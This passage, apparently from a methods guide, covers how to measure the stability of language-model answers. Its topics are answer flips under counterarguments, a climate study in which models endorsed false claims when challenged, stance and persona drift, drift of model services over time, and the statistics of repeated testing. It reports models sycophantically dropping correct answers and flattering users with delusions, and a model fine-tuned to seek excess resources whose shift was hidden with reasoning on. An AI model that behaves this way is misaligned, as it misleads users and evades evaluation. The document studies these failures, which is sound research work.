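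The researchers first told a model to write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for a wrong option. They then asked the model the question normally in a new chat. If it answered correctly, they presented the argument, introduced only by a statement that the reasoning supported another choice, and asked again. The *answer flip rate* is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandoned. All seven models ran at temperature 0 with reasoning off.

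In a second version, the researchers told the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session.

| Model | Flip rate, anonymous argument | Flip rate, "you wrote this" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

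A model choosing at random among four options would abandon a correct first answer 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so 97.3% of the time, so the arguments must have steered it towards the wrong option rather than just confusing it.

Attributing the argument to the model raised every flip rate, by 7.1 points on average. The argument's content was the same, so the attribution caused the extra flips. Ordinary chats are similar, because the transcript labels the model's earlier answers as its own.

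The length of the argument mattered less than the choice of model. Lengthening the argument from one sentence to ten raised the flip rate by about ten percentage points for the two smaller Qwen models and lowered it by 3.8 points for GPT-5.1. Nikeghbal and colleagues call the falls in the steadier models non-significant because the confidence intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is significant. GPT-5.1's fall from 25.1% to 21.3% is about 2.7 standard errors on the published figures, so the model probably does resist longer arguments better, perhaps because they contain more errors for it to detect.

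When the researchers swapped arguments between models, flip rates also depended more on which model was challenged than on which model wrote the argument. The challenged model explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and the model that wrote the argument explained 12.0%.

This design starts from correct answers, so every flip is a mistake, assuming the answer key is right. Most organ questions have no answer key, and a good argument for "benefit first" might justify a change. An evaluator who used this protocol for them would need people to judge the arguments first.

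The protocol also does not remove every social cue, because asking the same question twice, with a one-sided argument in between, may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Presenting an argument for the model's own answer would help measure that effect. The results also come from older or smaller models than the eight in FIGS, and models may change their answers less with reasoning on.

### The climate test of fifteen models

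In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London (UCL) released a widely reported study, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate summit. UCL researchers asked 15 models about established climate science, then simply disagreed with the correct answers instead of presenting prepared arguments. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, every model eventually endorsed a false claim. That would be true even if each model gave way on only a few questions.

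Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) reports several experiments and sensibly warns readers not to merge their denominators. The challenge experiment covered 15 models. The often-quoted figure of 33 models is for the wider research, and the 656 questions about climate policy belong to another experiment.

News outlets also disagree about the most striking figure, "eight out of 10":

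- Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* gives it as how often models abandoned correct facts when users mildly disagreed.
- TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* gives it as the share of models that changed their responses.
- IBTimes UK and UA.News' *UNESCO study finds AI vulnerable to climate misinformation* apply it only to answers that flipped. Of those, eight in ten flipped at the first disagreement.

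The accuracy figures rule out the first reading and fit the third. The models started at about 90% and lost 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated challenges. If 80% of the correct answers had flipped at the first mild disagreement, accuracy would have fallen by about 72 points. A loss of 31 to 35 points means that 34% to 39% of correct answers flipped. On the third reading, 80% of those flips came at the first challenge, which is about 28% to 31% of all correct answers and still a high rate. This assumes that the accuracy figures come from the same questions and that few wrong answers became right.

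### Questions that pull in both directions

A user can also put pressure on an answer by how she frames the next question. Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025) tested this in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* with 1,180 conversations on disputed topics in 12 areas, such as vaccines, nutrition and data privacy. Each conversation had about 15 questions, some supporting the opening premise and some challenging or reversing it. Three models searched the web before each reply, and a judge model, GPT-4o, labelled each reply supportive, critical, balanced or unclear.

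The *Chameleon Score* runs from 0 to 1 and combines three quantities:

score = √[(S² + K² + R²) ÷ 3]

S is the share of turn-to-turn transitions in which the stance label changes, and K is the average confidence of the replies in which it changes. R is the source re-use rate, the average share of a reply's sources that appeared earlier in the conversation. The table gives the results at temperature 0, and its last column applies the formula to the published averages.

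| Model | Stance changes per chat | Confidence | Source re-use | Published score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.4 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The published scores don't match the figures in the last column, which are calculated from averages. With this formula, the average of many scores can be higher than the score of the averages but never lower, yet the published score is lower for two of the three models. Even if GPT-4o mini's confidence had been zero, its score would have been at least 0.59. Either the researchers calculated the score in some other way or one of the published columns is wrong. The models rank in the same order either way, but the gaps between them differ.

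The score would be hard to interpret even without this problem. A model that never changed its stance but cited the same sources throughout would score 0.58, which Ratnakar and Raghavendra classify as severe. Evaluators interested in stability are better off using only the stance changes.

The questions and the search results could also explain those changes. Some of the questions ask for evidence against a claim, and a good reply will list that evidence. The judge may label that reply "critical" and the next one "supportive", even though the model's position is the same in both. Each search can also return pages that justify a change of position. GPT-4o mini's label changed in about nine of 14 transitions, far more often than Gemini's, so the models do differ in how closely their replies follow the question. It is unclear how many of the changes were drift.

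Ratnakar and Raghavendra attribute stance changes to narrow sourcing, because the changes correlated with source re-use at 0.43. But there were three models, one high on both measures and one low on both, so this correlation could appear even if re-using sources had no effect.

### Drift when nobody argues

Answers can change in a long conversation even when the user never disputes them. An early study of this effect, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), had pairs of chatbots talk to each other and found that they strayed from their system prompts within eight rounds.

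*Stable Personas* tested seven models both within and between conversations. Observers' ratings of intense personas fell between turns 6 and 18 of a conversation. Comparing only the start of new chats would miss this fading, because a persona can look the same at the start of every chat and still fade during each one.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied much longer conversations, in which a model writes and runs code for a user over hundreds of turns. The first version of the study used three sessions donated by real users, and the expanded version uses 57. At chosen points, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was. They recorded the answer and threw the copy away so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session.

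A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3. A 0 meant a personal claim, such as naming Python with no disclaimer, and a 3 meant the standard assistant reply that it has no preferences. The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text as long as the real session, which rules out length as the cause of any difference. The *drift gap* is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

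In the longest of the first three sessions, the researchers compared four Anthropic models at 12 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's was about zero. Across 23 models from ten organisations, the gap ranged from –0.15 to 1.00, and for 17 models it exceeded the researchers' threshold of 0.30 in absolute value. However, all 23 read a transcript that a Claude model had written, so the results for other companies' models show how they respond to another model's conversation, which may differ from how their own answers would drift.

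The larger set of sessions weakens the original finding. The average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165, and when the researchers compared five judge models, the gap was positive under some and negative under others. All five judges' scores showed more drift in Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so the order of the models is better supported than the size of the effect.

Unexpectedly, the gap was already there a tenth of the way through a session and shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones produced similar gaps, which suggests that the model reacts more to being in a coding session at all than to a gradual build-up of events. *Compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to save space, did not reset the effect. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of –0.03.

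Inserting a short reminder just before the question brought nearly all the models back close to the top score. But the reminder states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is almost the answer the judge rewards. The improvement shows that the models still follow a direct instruction late in a session, but it doesn't show that the reminder repaired some underlying change.

These questions are about the model's manner and preferences, so a gap in ContextEcho isn't a change of moral framework. But an evaluator could use the same copying method with her organ questions and compare the frameworks after a long chat with those after filler.

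### A simple model of leaving and returning

An evaluator who labels every turn can summarise the results with a *two-state Markov chain*. At each turn, the conversation is either still in its original framework or has left it. In this model, the chance of moving from one state to the other depends only on the current state and stays the same throughout the conversation.

Suppose the chance of leaving is 10% per turn and the chance of returning is 5%. If h is the share of conversations that hold the framework now, the share after the next turn is:

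next h = 0.90 × h + 0.05 × (1 – h)

All conversations start with the framework, so h is 1 at the beginning. It then falls to 0.90, 0.815, 0.743, 0.681 and 0.629. After five turns, about 63% of the conversations hold the framework. In general, after t turns:

h = 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.85ᵗ

The second term shrinks towards zero, so in the long run a third of conversations hold the framework at any given turn, regardless of how they started. This share is the chance of returning divided by the sum of the two chances, or 0.05 ÷ 0.15.

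The chain also connects the two SYCON measures, the number of flips and the turn of the first flip. The chance that the model keeps its starting answer through all five turns is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The other 4 points of the 63% are conversations in which it left that answer and came back. The model flips an average of 0.46 times in five turns, and its first flip comes at turn 10 on average, well after a five-round test has ended.

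The long-run figure is much less certain than the five-turn one. In 100 conversations of five turns, the evaluator would expect to see about 41 departures but only about four returns, because few conversations stay outside the framework for long. She would estimate a long-run share of about 19% if she happened to see two returns, and 48% if she saw eight. She needs longer conversations to estimate the long-run share more precisely.

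#### When the chances are not constant

The climate test shows how the assumption of a constant chance of flipping can fail. If about 29% of correct answers flipped at the first challenge and the same share of the rest flipped at the second, the total would reach about 50%. The total after all the challenges was only 34% to 39%, so the answers that survived the first challenge must have been much less likely to flip later.

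That pattern can appear even if each conversation's chance of leaving the framework stays constant. Suppose half the conversations never leave, the other half have a 20% chance of leaving at each turn, and none return. The overall chance of leaving is 10% at the first turn. By the sixth, most of the conversations that can leave have done so, and the chance among all those still in the framework is about 5%. The evaluator might conclude that the model had become more resistant when only the mix of questions had changed. Estimating the chances separately for each question would help if she has enough repeats.

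Growing pressure, as in the FIGS scenarios, should raise the chance that the chat model leaves its answer. A decisive new fact can change that chance in a single turn, and such a turn doesn't belong in a model of drift. Labelling errors can make the chat model appear to leave its answer or return to it when it hasn't.

The transcript is another reason to doubt the assumption. A conversation that left the framework ten turns ago may contain ten answers under the new principle, while one that left a turn ago contains only one. The chain assigns both the same 5% chance of returning, although the chat model's input is very different in each case.

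The evaluator can check whether the chain fits by calculating, at each turn, the chance that a conversation still holding the framework will leave it. If that chance stays near 10%, the chain is a reasonable summary. If it rises or falls steadily, she should report the figure for each turn and avoid projecting beyond the last turn she tested. Widely spaced measurements can't show whether the chain fits. With these chances, the chain is within three percentage points of its long-run share after 20 turns, so someone who first measured at turn 100 would see an effect that seemed to have been there from the start.

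## Asking the same questions again over weeks and months

Suppose the evaluator runs her organ test in March and again in June, with the same questions and settings. In March, 80% of the answers to one question are "need first", but in June only 50% are. If she has enough repeats to rule out random variation between samples, something changed between the two dates. She could not have detected that change by running a second batch in March.

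When an answer changes over weeks or months, the provider may have put a new model behind the old name or edited only the system prompt. It may also have moved the model to different software or hardware, or started storing the model's numbers with fewer digits to save money (*quantisation*). If the model can search the web, it may have found new pages, which is the cause most likely to justify a new answer. For example, if a transplant authority published new rules in May, a model that follows them in June has made a warranted update.

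*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The researchers tested the API model "gpt-5-chat-latest" twice, two months apart, and the balance between helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, and harmful behaviour, such as flattery, reversed. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI had pointed that name at a new version, which it can do at any time. A change in Kimi K2, the language model that played the user, could also have altered the conversations, since the researchers reached it through an online service too.

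A change in a model can also show in its answers at one reasoning setting but not at another. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, extra training on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and asked whether it would accept more resources or influence than its task needed. With reasoning on, it declined almost as often as a copy trained only on good advice (a difference of 1.2 percentage points, within the noise). With reasoning off, it declined 30.4 points less often than the copy. An evaluator who repeated the questions only with reasoning on would have found the model stable, so the questions are worth repeating at more than one reasoning setting.

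### The 2024 election study

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed record of answers over time. The researchers questioned 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Newer models have since replaced all the main ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, so the results describe older models, but the study's design is still useful.

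Eight of the models had no internet access. Perplexity's model could search the web, and the researchers built three more searching models by giving a Google search tool to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, which made 12,606 prompts, and added 32 questions from standard tests. The questions were of three types:

| Type | Number | Example | What could change the answer |
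|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | 415 | Which candidate do voters think will handle the economy best? | News about the election, or a change in the system |
| Endogenous | 158 | What was the debate around healthcare before 2024? | A change in the system |
| Baseline | 32 | Arithmetic, general knowledge and medical exam questions | A change in the system unrelated to elections |

The last two types are *control questions*, whose answers should stay the same whatever happens in the campaign. If a model that can search changes its answers only on the exogenous questions, the news is a likely cause. If its answers to the control questions change too, the evaluator should suspect that the system is the cause.

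To save money on a study that still cost over $33,000, Cen and colleagues asked the baseline questions and most of the endogenous ones only once a week. Weekly controls can date a change only to within a week, which makes the change harder to match with a daily series.

The 22 versions of each question were the plain wording and 21 variations, such as adding "I am a Democrat" at the start or "Explain your reasoning" at the end. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers varied most with the identity the user claimed, and GPT-4's generally varied least. The researchers used only the plain wording to track changes over time.

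#### Sudden changes in the answers

Cen and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding and measured its distance from the average embedding of that model's answers to the same question over the whole period. A lasting jump in this distance suggests that something changed on the day it began.

They found jumps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last has a likely explanation, because OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4o" to a newer version at that time. (The paper is inconsistent here, though. It first reports this jump in GPT-4o without search and later says that it appears only in the version with search.)

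The 3 September jump is harder to explain. It appeared in several GPT and Claude models but not in Gemini, and two competing companies are unlikely to have updated several models on the same day. The researchers also used fixed versions of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an update should not have affected them. According to a footnote, the researchers switched to a different Perplexity model on 3 September, which probably required an edit to their own code. Some other change to that code seems at least as likely to have caused the jump as simultaneous updates by OpenAI and Anthropic.

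The jumps in the embeddings also reflected little change in meaning. Before 3 September, a typical Claude 3.5 Sonnet reply to a question about vote shares began by saying that an accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards, a typical reply began with an apology and then said the same thing.

Measuring each answer's distance from the average over the whole period can also hide a change. Suppose a model gives one answer every day for the first half of the study and a different one for the second half. Both answers are equally far from the average, so the graph shows no jump. In this study, a switch in mid-September would have been nearly invisible. Comparing every later answer with those from the first few weeks avoids this problem.

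Answers also varied from day to day between the jumps, most of all for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Cen and colleagues call this variation unexplained, partly because they ran the offline models at temperature 0. But rounding and batching can cause variation even at temperature 0, so it could have arisen without a cause that builds up over months. Asking each question several times a day would have shown how much of the variation occurs within a single day.

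A 128-token limit on replies caused more trouble, because the searching models often reached it before giving an answer. Around 11 October, more of the searching GPT-4o's replies were cut short, which may have produced another jump. The searching Claude looked very stable, apparently because many of its replies did little more than restate the question, so the limit may also have made it seem more stable than it was.

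### Monitoring a model service

An evaluator who can't afford thousands of questions a day can send a small fixed set of prompts and check whether the distribution of answers has changed. The method has four steps:

1. Ask each prompt many times and save the answers as a baseline.
2. Ask the same prompts again every few hours or days.
3. Calculate how far the new answers are from the baseline.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance is larger than normal variation would produce.

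Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor like this. Each check, which they call a fingerprint, takes 800 short requests and usually less than ten minutes. The monitor keeps only the first token of each answer and turns it into an embedding. It then calculates the *energy distance* between the old and new answers to each prompt:

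distance = 2 × average gap between an old and a new answer – average gap between two old answers – average gap between two new answers

The same formula works for framework labels if the gap is 0 for matching labels and 1 for different ones. Suppose the evaluator's March sample has eight "need first" answers and two "benefit first", and her June sample has five of each. The average gap between a March and a June answer is 0.5. Labels differ in 16 of the 45 pairs within the March sample and in 25 of the 45 pairs within the June sample. The distance is 2 × 0.5 − 16/45 − 25/45 = 4/45, or about 0.09.

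To check whether 0.09 is unusual, she can run a *permutation test*. She pools all 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the distance. About 35% of the possible splits give a distance at least as large as hers, so these samples are weak evidence of a change. If she had 100 answers from each date with the same percentages, fewer than one split in 10,000 would give a distance that large.

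Leshin and colleagues add up the distances for all the prompts before they run this test, so that small changes in several prompts can count together. They also have to allow for repeated checking, because a monitor that ran every hour and raised an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 0.05 would average more than one false alarm a day. Their monitor instead combines the evidence from successive checks using *e-values*, which can limit the overall chance of a false alarm however often it checks. The limit depends on the chosen alarm threshold. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

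#### Testing the monitor

To test the monitor, the researchers hosted models themselves, took a fingerprint every hour and then changed one thing without adjusting the monitor.

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantisation | 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in Qwen2.5-14B | 1 |
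| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The monitor raised no false alarms, but it took only "a few" fingerprints before each change, so the tests can't rule out an occasional false alarm over months of use. The models in the examples were also small, and a provider's update may be subtler than a switch from Qwen to Llama. The monitor was slow to detect the temperature change, which shows that it can miss a small shift for most of a day even when it checks every hour.

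#### One model name, several providers

Many companies can host the same open model. Leshin and colleagues monitored Moonshot's Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct on several services. In November 2025, Moonshot's own service was completely stable, while almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's version set off an alarm. DeepInfra may have been sending requests to machines with different set-ups, since it is unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours. If so, its answers were always unstable, and no single baseline could represent them.

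In a two-day comparison, each provider's fingerprints were more like one another than like any rival's, which made it possible to identify the company serving the model. In December 2025, the monitor also flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. This single case is the best evidence from outside the laboratory that the monitor detects real changes. Most of the researchers work at Project VAIL, which runs the monitor, so independent tests would be useful.

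An evaluator should record which company served the model as well as the model's name. If she used Moonshot in March and DeepInfra in June, she could mistake a difference between providers for a change over time.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) started much of the interest in this subject. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

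Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the paper measured behaviour, which a company can change cheaply with further training, and not ability. In the code test, the June version added formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the success rate was 52% for the March version and 70% for the June version.

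The essay also pointed out that the paper's first version tested only prime numbers, on which a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In the essay's own test of 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite, so neither seemed able to tell primes from composites.

The 84.0% and 51.1% figures come from the revised paper, which includes 500 composites. They seem to contradict the essay, probably because the essay used harder numbers, with no factor below 30. Only about 5% of the composites in the range are that hard, and many of the rest are easy to spot because they are even or end in 5. The March version probably recognised the easy ones and guessed "prime" for the others.

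Most of the fall in accuracy seems to come from a change in how GPT-4 answered. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June. When the researchers asked for a plain yes or no, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a much smaller drop.

The opinion survey in the same study is closer to a test of principles. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 both answered nearly all of the survey's 1,506 questions, but 27% of the answers changed between them. Rerunning the March version changed only 2.8% of its answers, and rerunning the June version changed 7.0%. These reruns are the most useful part of the design because they show that random variation can explain only a small part of the 27%. GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, partly because the June version responded that it had no personal opinions.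 Because this drop measures only how often GPT-4 answered, it doesn't show whether the opinions changed.

Comparing two versions also doesn't show what happened between them. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months of that year and found that its scores changed in steps, once between March and April and again between June and July. On a test of recognising emotions, its score rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July and was back at 25.1% in September, so testing only in June and September would have shown almost no change.

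### From a detected change to its cause

None of these measures detects a change in framework. The two organ answers that rested on different principles both began with "Patient A is sicker", so a monitor that checks only the first token would treat them as identical. If the model started putting "Patient" in bold, the same monitor could raise an alarm even if the model's principles had not changed. An evaluator can use a cheap monitor to decide when to run her full question set early, but she still needs to run it on a regular schedule and label the reason that decided each answer.

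If the labels show a change, she can narrow down the cause by varying the date and the version separately. For example, she could test a fixed version in March, then test it again in June alongside its successor. A change in the old version's answers between March and June points to the serving system or her own set-up, while a difference between the two versions in June points to the model. Chen and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, because OpenAI offered both versions through its API at the same time. Cicek and colleagues asked true-or-false questions in two rounds, but they can't separate the causes because they used a different model each year.

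Other parts of the system can change even when the model version stays the same, as the Parasail case shows. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) therefore treats the date of testing as part of the system under test, along with the model version and the request settings. Providers also retire old versions, sometimes within months, so there may be little time to repeat the questions on the same version.

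The judge model can change too. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. To keep them the same, the evaluator should save the March answers and have one version of the judge label them again alongside the June answers.

The pattern of changes gives further clues, though each has exceptions:

| Pattern | Where to look first |
|---|---|
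| Only the searching models change | New web pages or the search tool |
| Only the latest-version name changes, and the fixed version stays the same | A new model behind the name |
| Organ answers change and control answers don't | Training, filters or instructions aimed at medical or ethical questions |
| Models from several companies change on the same day | The evaluator's own code, prompts or judge |

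The third pattern depends on control questions that are sensitive enough to change. A model that always gets a simple sum right will probably keep doing so even after an update that changes its answers to close moral questions. Some of the controls should be open questions on another subject, to which the model gives mixed answers in March. The evaluator can also run a small open model on her computer, using the same files and software throughout. If that model's answers also shift in June, the fault is probably in her test.

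## How many questions and repeats are enough

An informal test posted online put ten yes-or-no dilemmas from philosophy to three chat models and asked each question in three separate sessions. Three matching answers are weak evidence of a settled position. A model that picked "yes" or "no" at random would give three matching answers a quarter of the time, and a model that gave its usual answer only 70% of the time would give it in all three sessions about a third of the time.

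Three answers establish little about how often a model gives a particular answer. An *exact 95% interval* excludes only the rates that would make a result this extreme very unlikely, with less than a 2.5% chance in either direction. A model that gave a particular answer 29% of the time would have a 2.5% chance of giving it three times out of three (0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 0.025), so the interval for three out of three runs from 29% to 100%. If the evaluator uses the same three sessions to learn the model's usual answer, the interval starts lower, at 16%, because the first answer is bound to match and only the other two test the model's consistency.

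In the test's second round, each model read a counterargument and answered three more times. On one dilemma, a model went from three "yes" answers to three "no" answers. Even if the counterargument had no effect, three "yes" and three "no" answers would split this way, with all of one kind before it and all of the other after, one time in ten. Nokhiz and colleagues compared three pairs of answers per scenario, but the pairs weren't independent, since each answer belonged to two of them.

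### What a run of stable answers rules out

Suppose the evaluator decides in advance that one of her organ questions should get a "need first" answer, and counts any other framework as drift. If the model drifts at a rate p, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent repeats without drifting. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest drift rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

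highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Repeats with no drift | Drift rates ruled out (one-sided, 95%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 63% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 30 | above 10% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 299 | above 1% |

"One-sided" means that the whole 5% risk of error is that the true drift rate is above the limit, because a run with no drift gives an observed rate of zero and the true rate can't be lower than that. For 30 repeats or more, dividing 3 by the number of repeats gives nearly the same limit.

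If one answer in 59 repeats drifts, the limit rises from 5% to about 7.8%, and the evaluator would have needed 93 repeats to rule out a 5% drift rate. She shouldn't carry on to 93 after seeing the drifted answer, though, because a model that drifts 5% of the time would then have two chances to pass, and would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. She has to fix the number of repeats, or the rule for adding more, before she starts.

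The table also assumes that the repeats are independent and equally likely to drift. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than this assumption predicts, especially when models act as agents. If a model drifts only when a request reaches a particular group of servers, 59 chats in one afternoon could all miss the problem. Spreading them over several days and times of day makes that less likely.

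Labelling errors can make a stable model look unstable. If a judge model wrongly flags 5% of consistent answers, a perfectly stable model has less than a 5% chance of getting through 59 repeats without a flag, so a test this strict depends on checking the flagged answers by hand.

### Why repeats can't replace questions

If all 120 answers in the organ test (ten to each of 12 questions) keep their framework, the average drift rate across the questions is probably below 2.5%. But any single question could still have a drift rate of up to 26%, because each was asked only ten times.

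The result is much weaker evidence about other organ questions, because for them the evaluator has a sample of 12, not 120. Even if she had drawn the 12 at random from a large pool and knew that all 12 were stable, she could rule out only that more than 22% of the pool was unstable. Repeating the same questions a thousand more times would not lower that 22% limit.

Survey statisticians measure this problem with the *design effect*, which is how many times larger the variance of an average becomes when the answers come in groups. For m repeats per question, it is:

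design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the answers that comes from differences between questions. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective number of answers, which is how many independent answers would carry the same information. If ρ is 0, a repeat adds as much information as a new question. When ρ is 1, every repeat gives the same answer as the first, so the effective number of answers equals the number of questions.

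#### Nine hundred answers about dental X-rays

The design effect makes a large difference in a study of ChatGPT's accuracy in dentistry. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, Morales Morillo, Iturralde Fernández and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 30 questions about the use of X-rays in orthodontics, 30 times each. They opened a new chat for every answer and asked from two accounts at three times of day. Two experts graded the 900 answers, and a third settled their disagreements.

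ChatGPT's answers were fully correct 34.1% of the time, with a published 95% interval of 31.0% to 37.2%. That is the interval for 900 independent answers:

1.96 × √(0.341 × 0.659 ÷ 900) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points either way

But the answers were far from independent. ChatGPT was fully correct all 30 times on seven questions and never fully correct on 14 others. If ρ were 0.7, the design effect would be 1 + 29 × 0.7 = 21.3. The 900 answers would then give only as much information as about 42 independent answers, and the interval would be roughly 20% to 48%.

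The paper lists the grades for every question, so a reader can calculate ρ instead of assuming it. The variance is about 0.182 between questions and 0.049 between repeats, which makes ρ about 0.79. The 900 answers therefore give about as much information as 38 independent ones. The interval is roughly 18% to 50%, including a small allowance for estimating the variance from only 30 questions.

Most of the repeats barely narrowed this interval. With the same ρ, five repeats per question would have been equivalent to about 36 independent answers, and no number of repeats could have been equivalent to more than 39. Morales Morillo and colleagues would have needed about 730 questions to estimate accuracy on questions of this kind to within 3.1 points.

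The narrow interval is still defensible if the claim concerns only those 30 questions. For example, a dental school might want to know how often ChatGPT correctly answers the questions on the school's own fixed list. Differences between the questions then add no uncertainty, because the school isn't generalizing to other questions. The interval should be even narrower than the published one, at about 1.4 points either way. The RAND-led study's 100 repeats of 30 questions are useful in the same way, since they measure the answers to each of those questions precisely.

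The orthodontic paper also reports an interval of the wider kind, a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.965 around a percentage agreement of 0.938. Its abstract describes this as agreement between the graders, but the published grades give exactly the same figure and interval if 0.938 is the agreement between ChatGPT's repeated answers, with partial credit for neighbouring grades, and the 30 questions are the sample. So the paper treats 900 answers as the sample for accuracy and 30 questions as the sample for repeatability. A reader who compares the two intervals will think accuracy was measured for a wider range of questions than it was.

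### Clustered standard errors

A *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. When test questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, the usual remedy is to use *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences that Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adjusts it for every pair of answers within a group. The standard error grows if answers in a group tend to fall on the same side of the overall average, and stays the same if they are unrelated.

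Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, compared the two calculations on results from Anthropic's models. For DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It hardly changed for RACE-H, another reading test.

Because repeats of one question are also a group, Miller advises evaluators to average the repeats for each question and calculate the standard error from those averages. In the orthodontic study, this gives a standard error of 7.8 points, compared with 1.6 when all 900 answers are pooled.

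Miller's formula for the variance of the overall score also shows when to stop repeating:

variance = (variance between questions + variance between repeats ÷ K) ÷ n

K is the number of repeats per question, and n is the number of questions. Repeats reduce only the second term, so they stop helping once it is much smaller than the first. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two repeats instead of one cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. In the orthodontic data, where the questions differed far more than the repeats, repeats could remove at most 21% of the variance.

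Miller warns against lowering the temperature to remove the second term instead of adding repeats. Temperature 0 can turn a slight preference into a fixed answer, which moves the variation into the first term, the variance between questions, where repeats can't reduce it. In his true-or-false example, that variance triples.

### Intervals for small question sets

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that tests with fewer than a few hundred questions are often too small for this approximation. They simulated tests with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, normal intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the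 time, and the share was lower for smaller tests.

The problem is most obvious for very stable models, because the normal interval has zero width when every answer agrees. The table shows the results of applying four methods to small sets of repeats.

| Matching answers | Normal | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 29% to 100% | 44% to 100% | 40% to 99% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 55% to nearly 100% | 60% to 98% | 59% to 98% |
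| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to nearly 100% |

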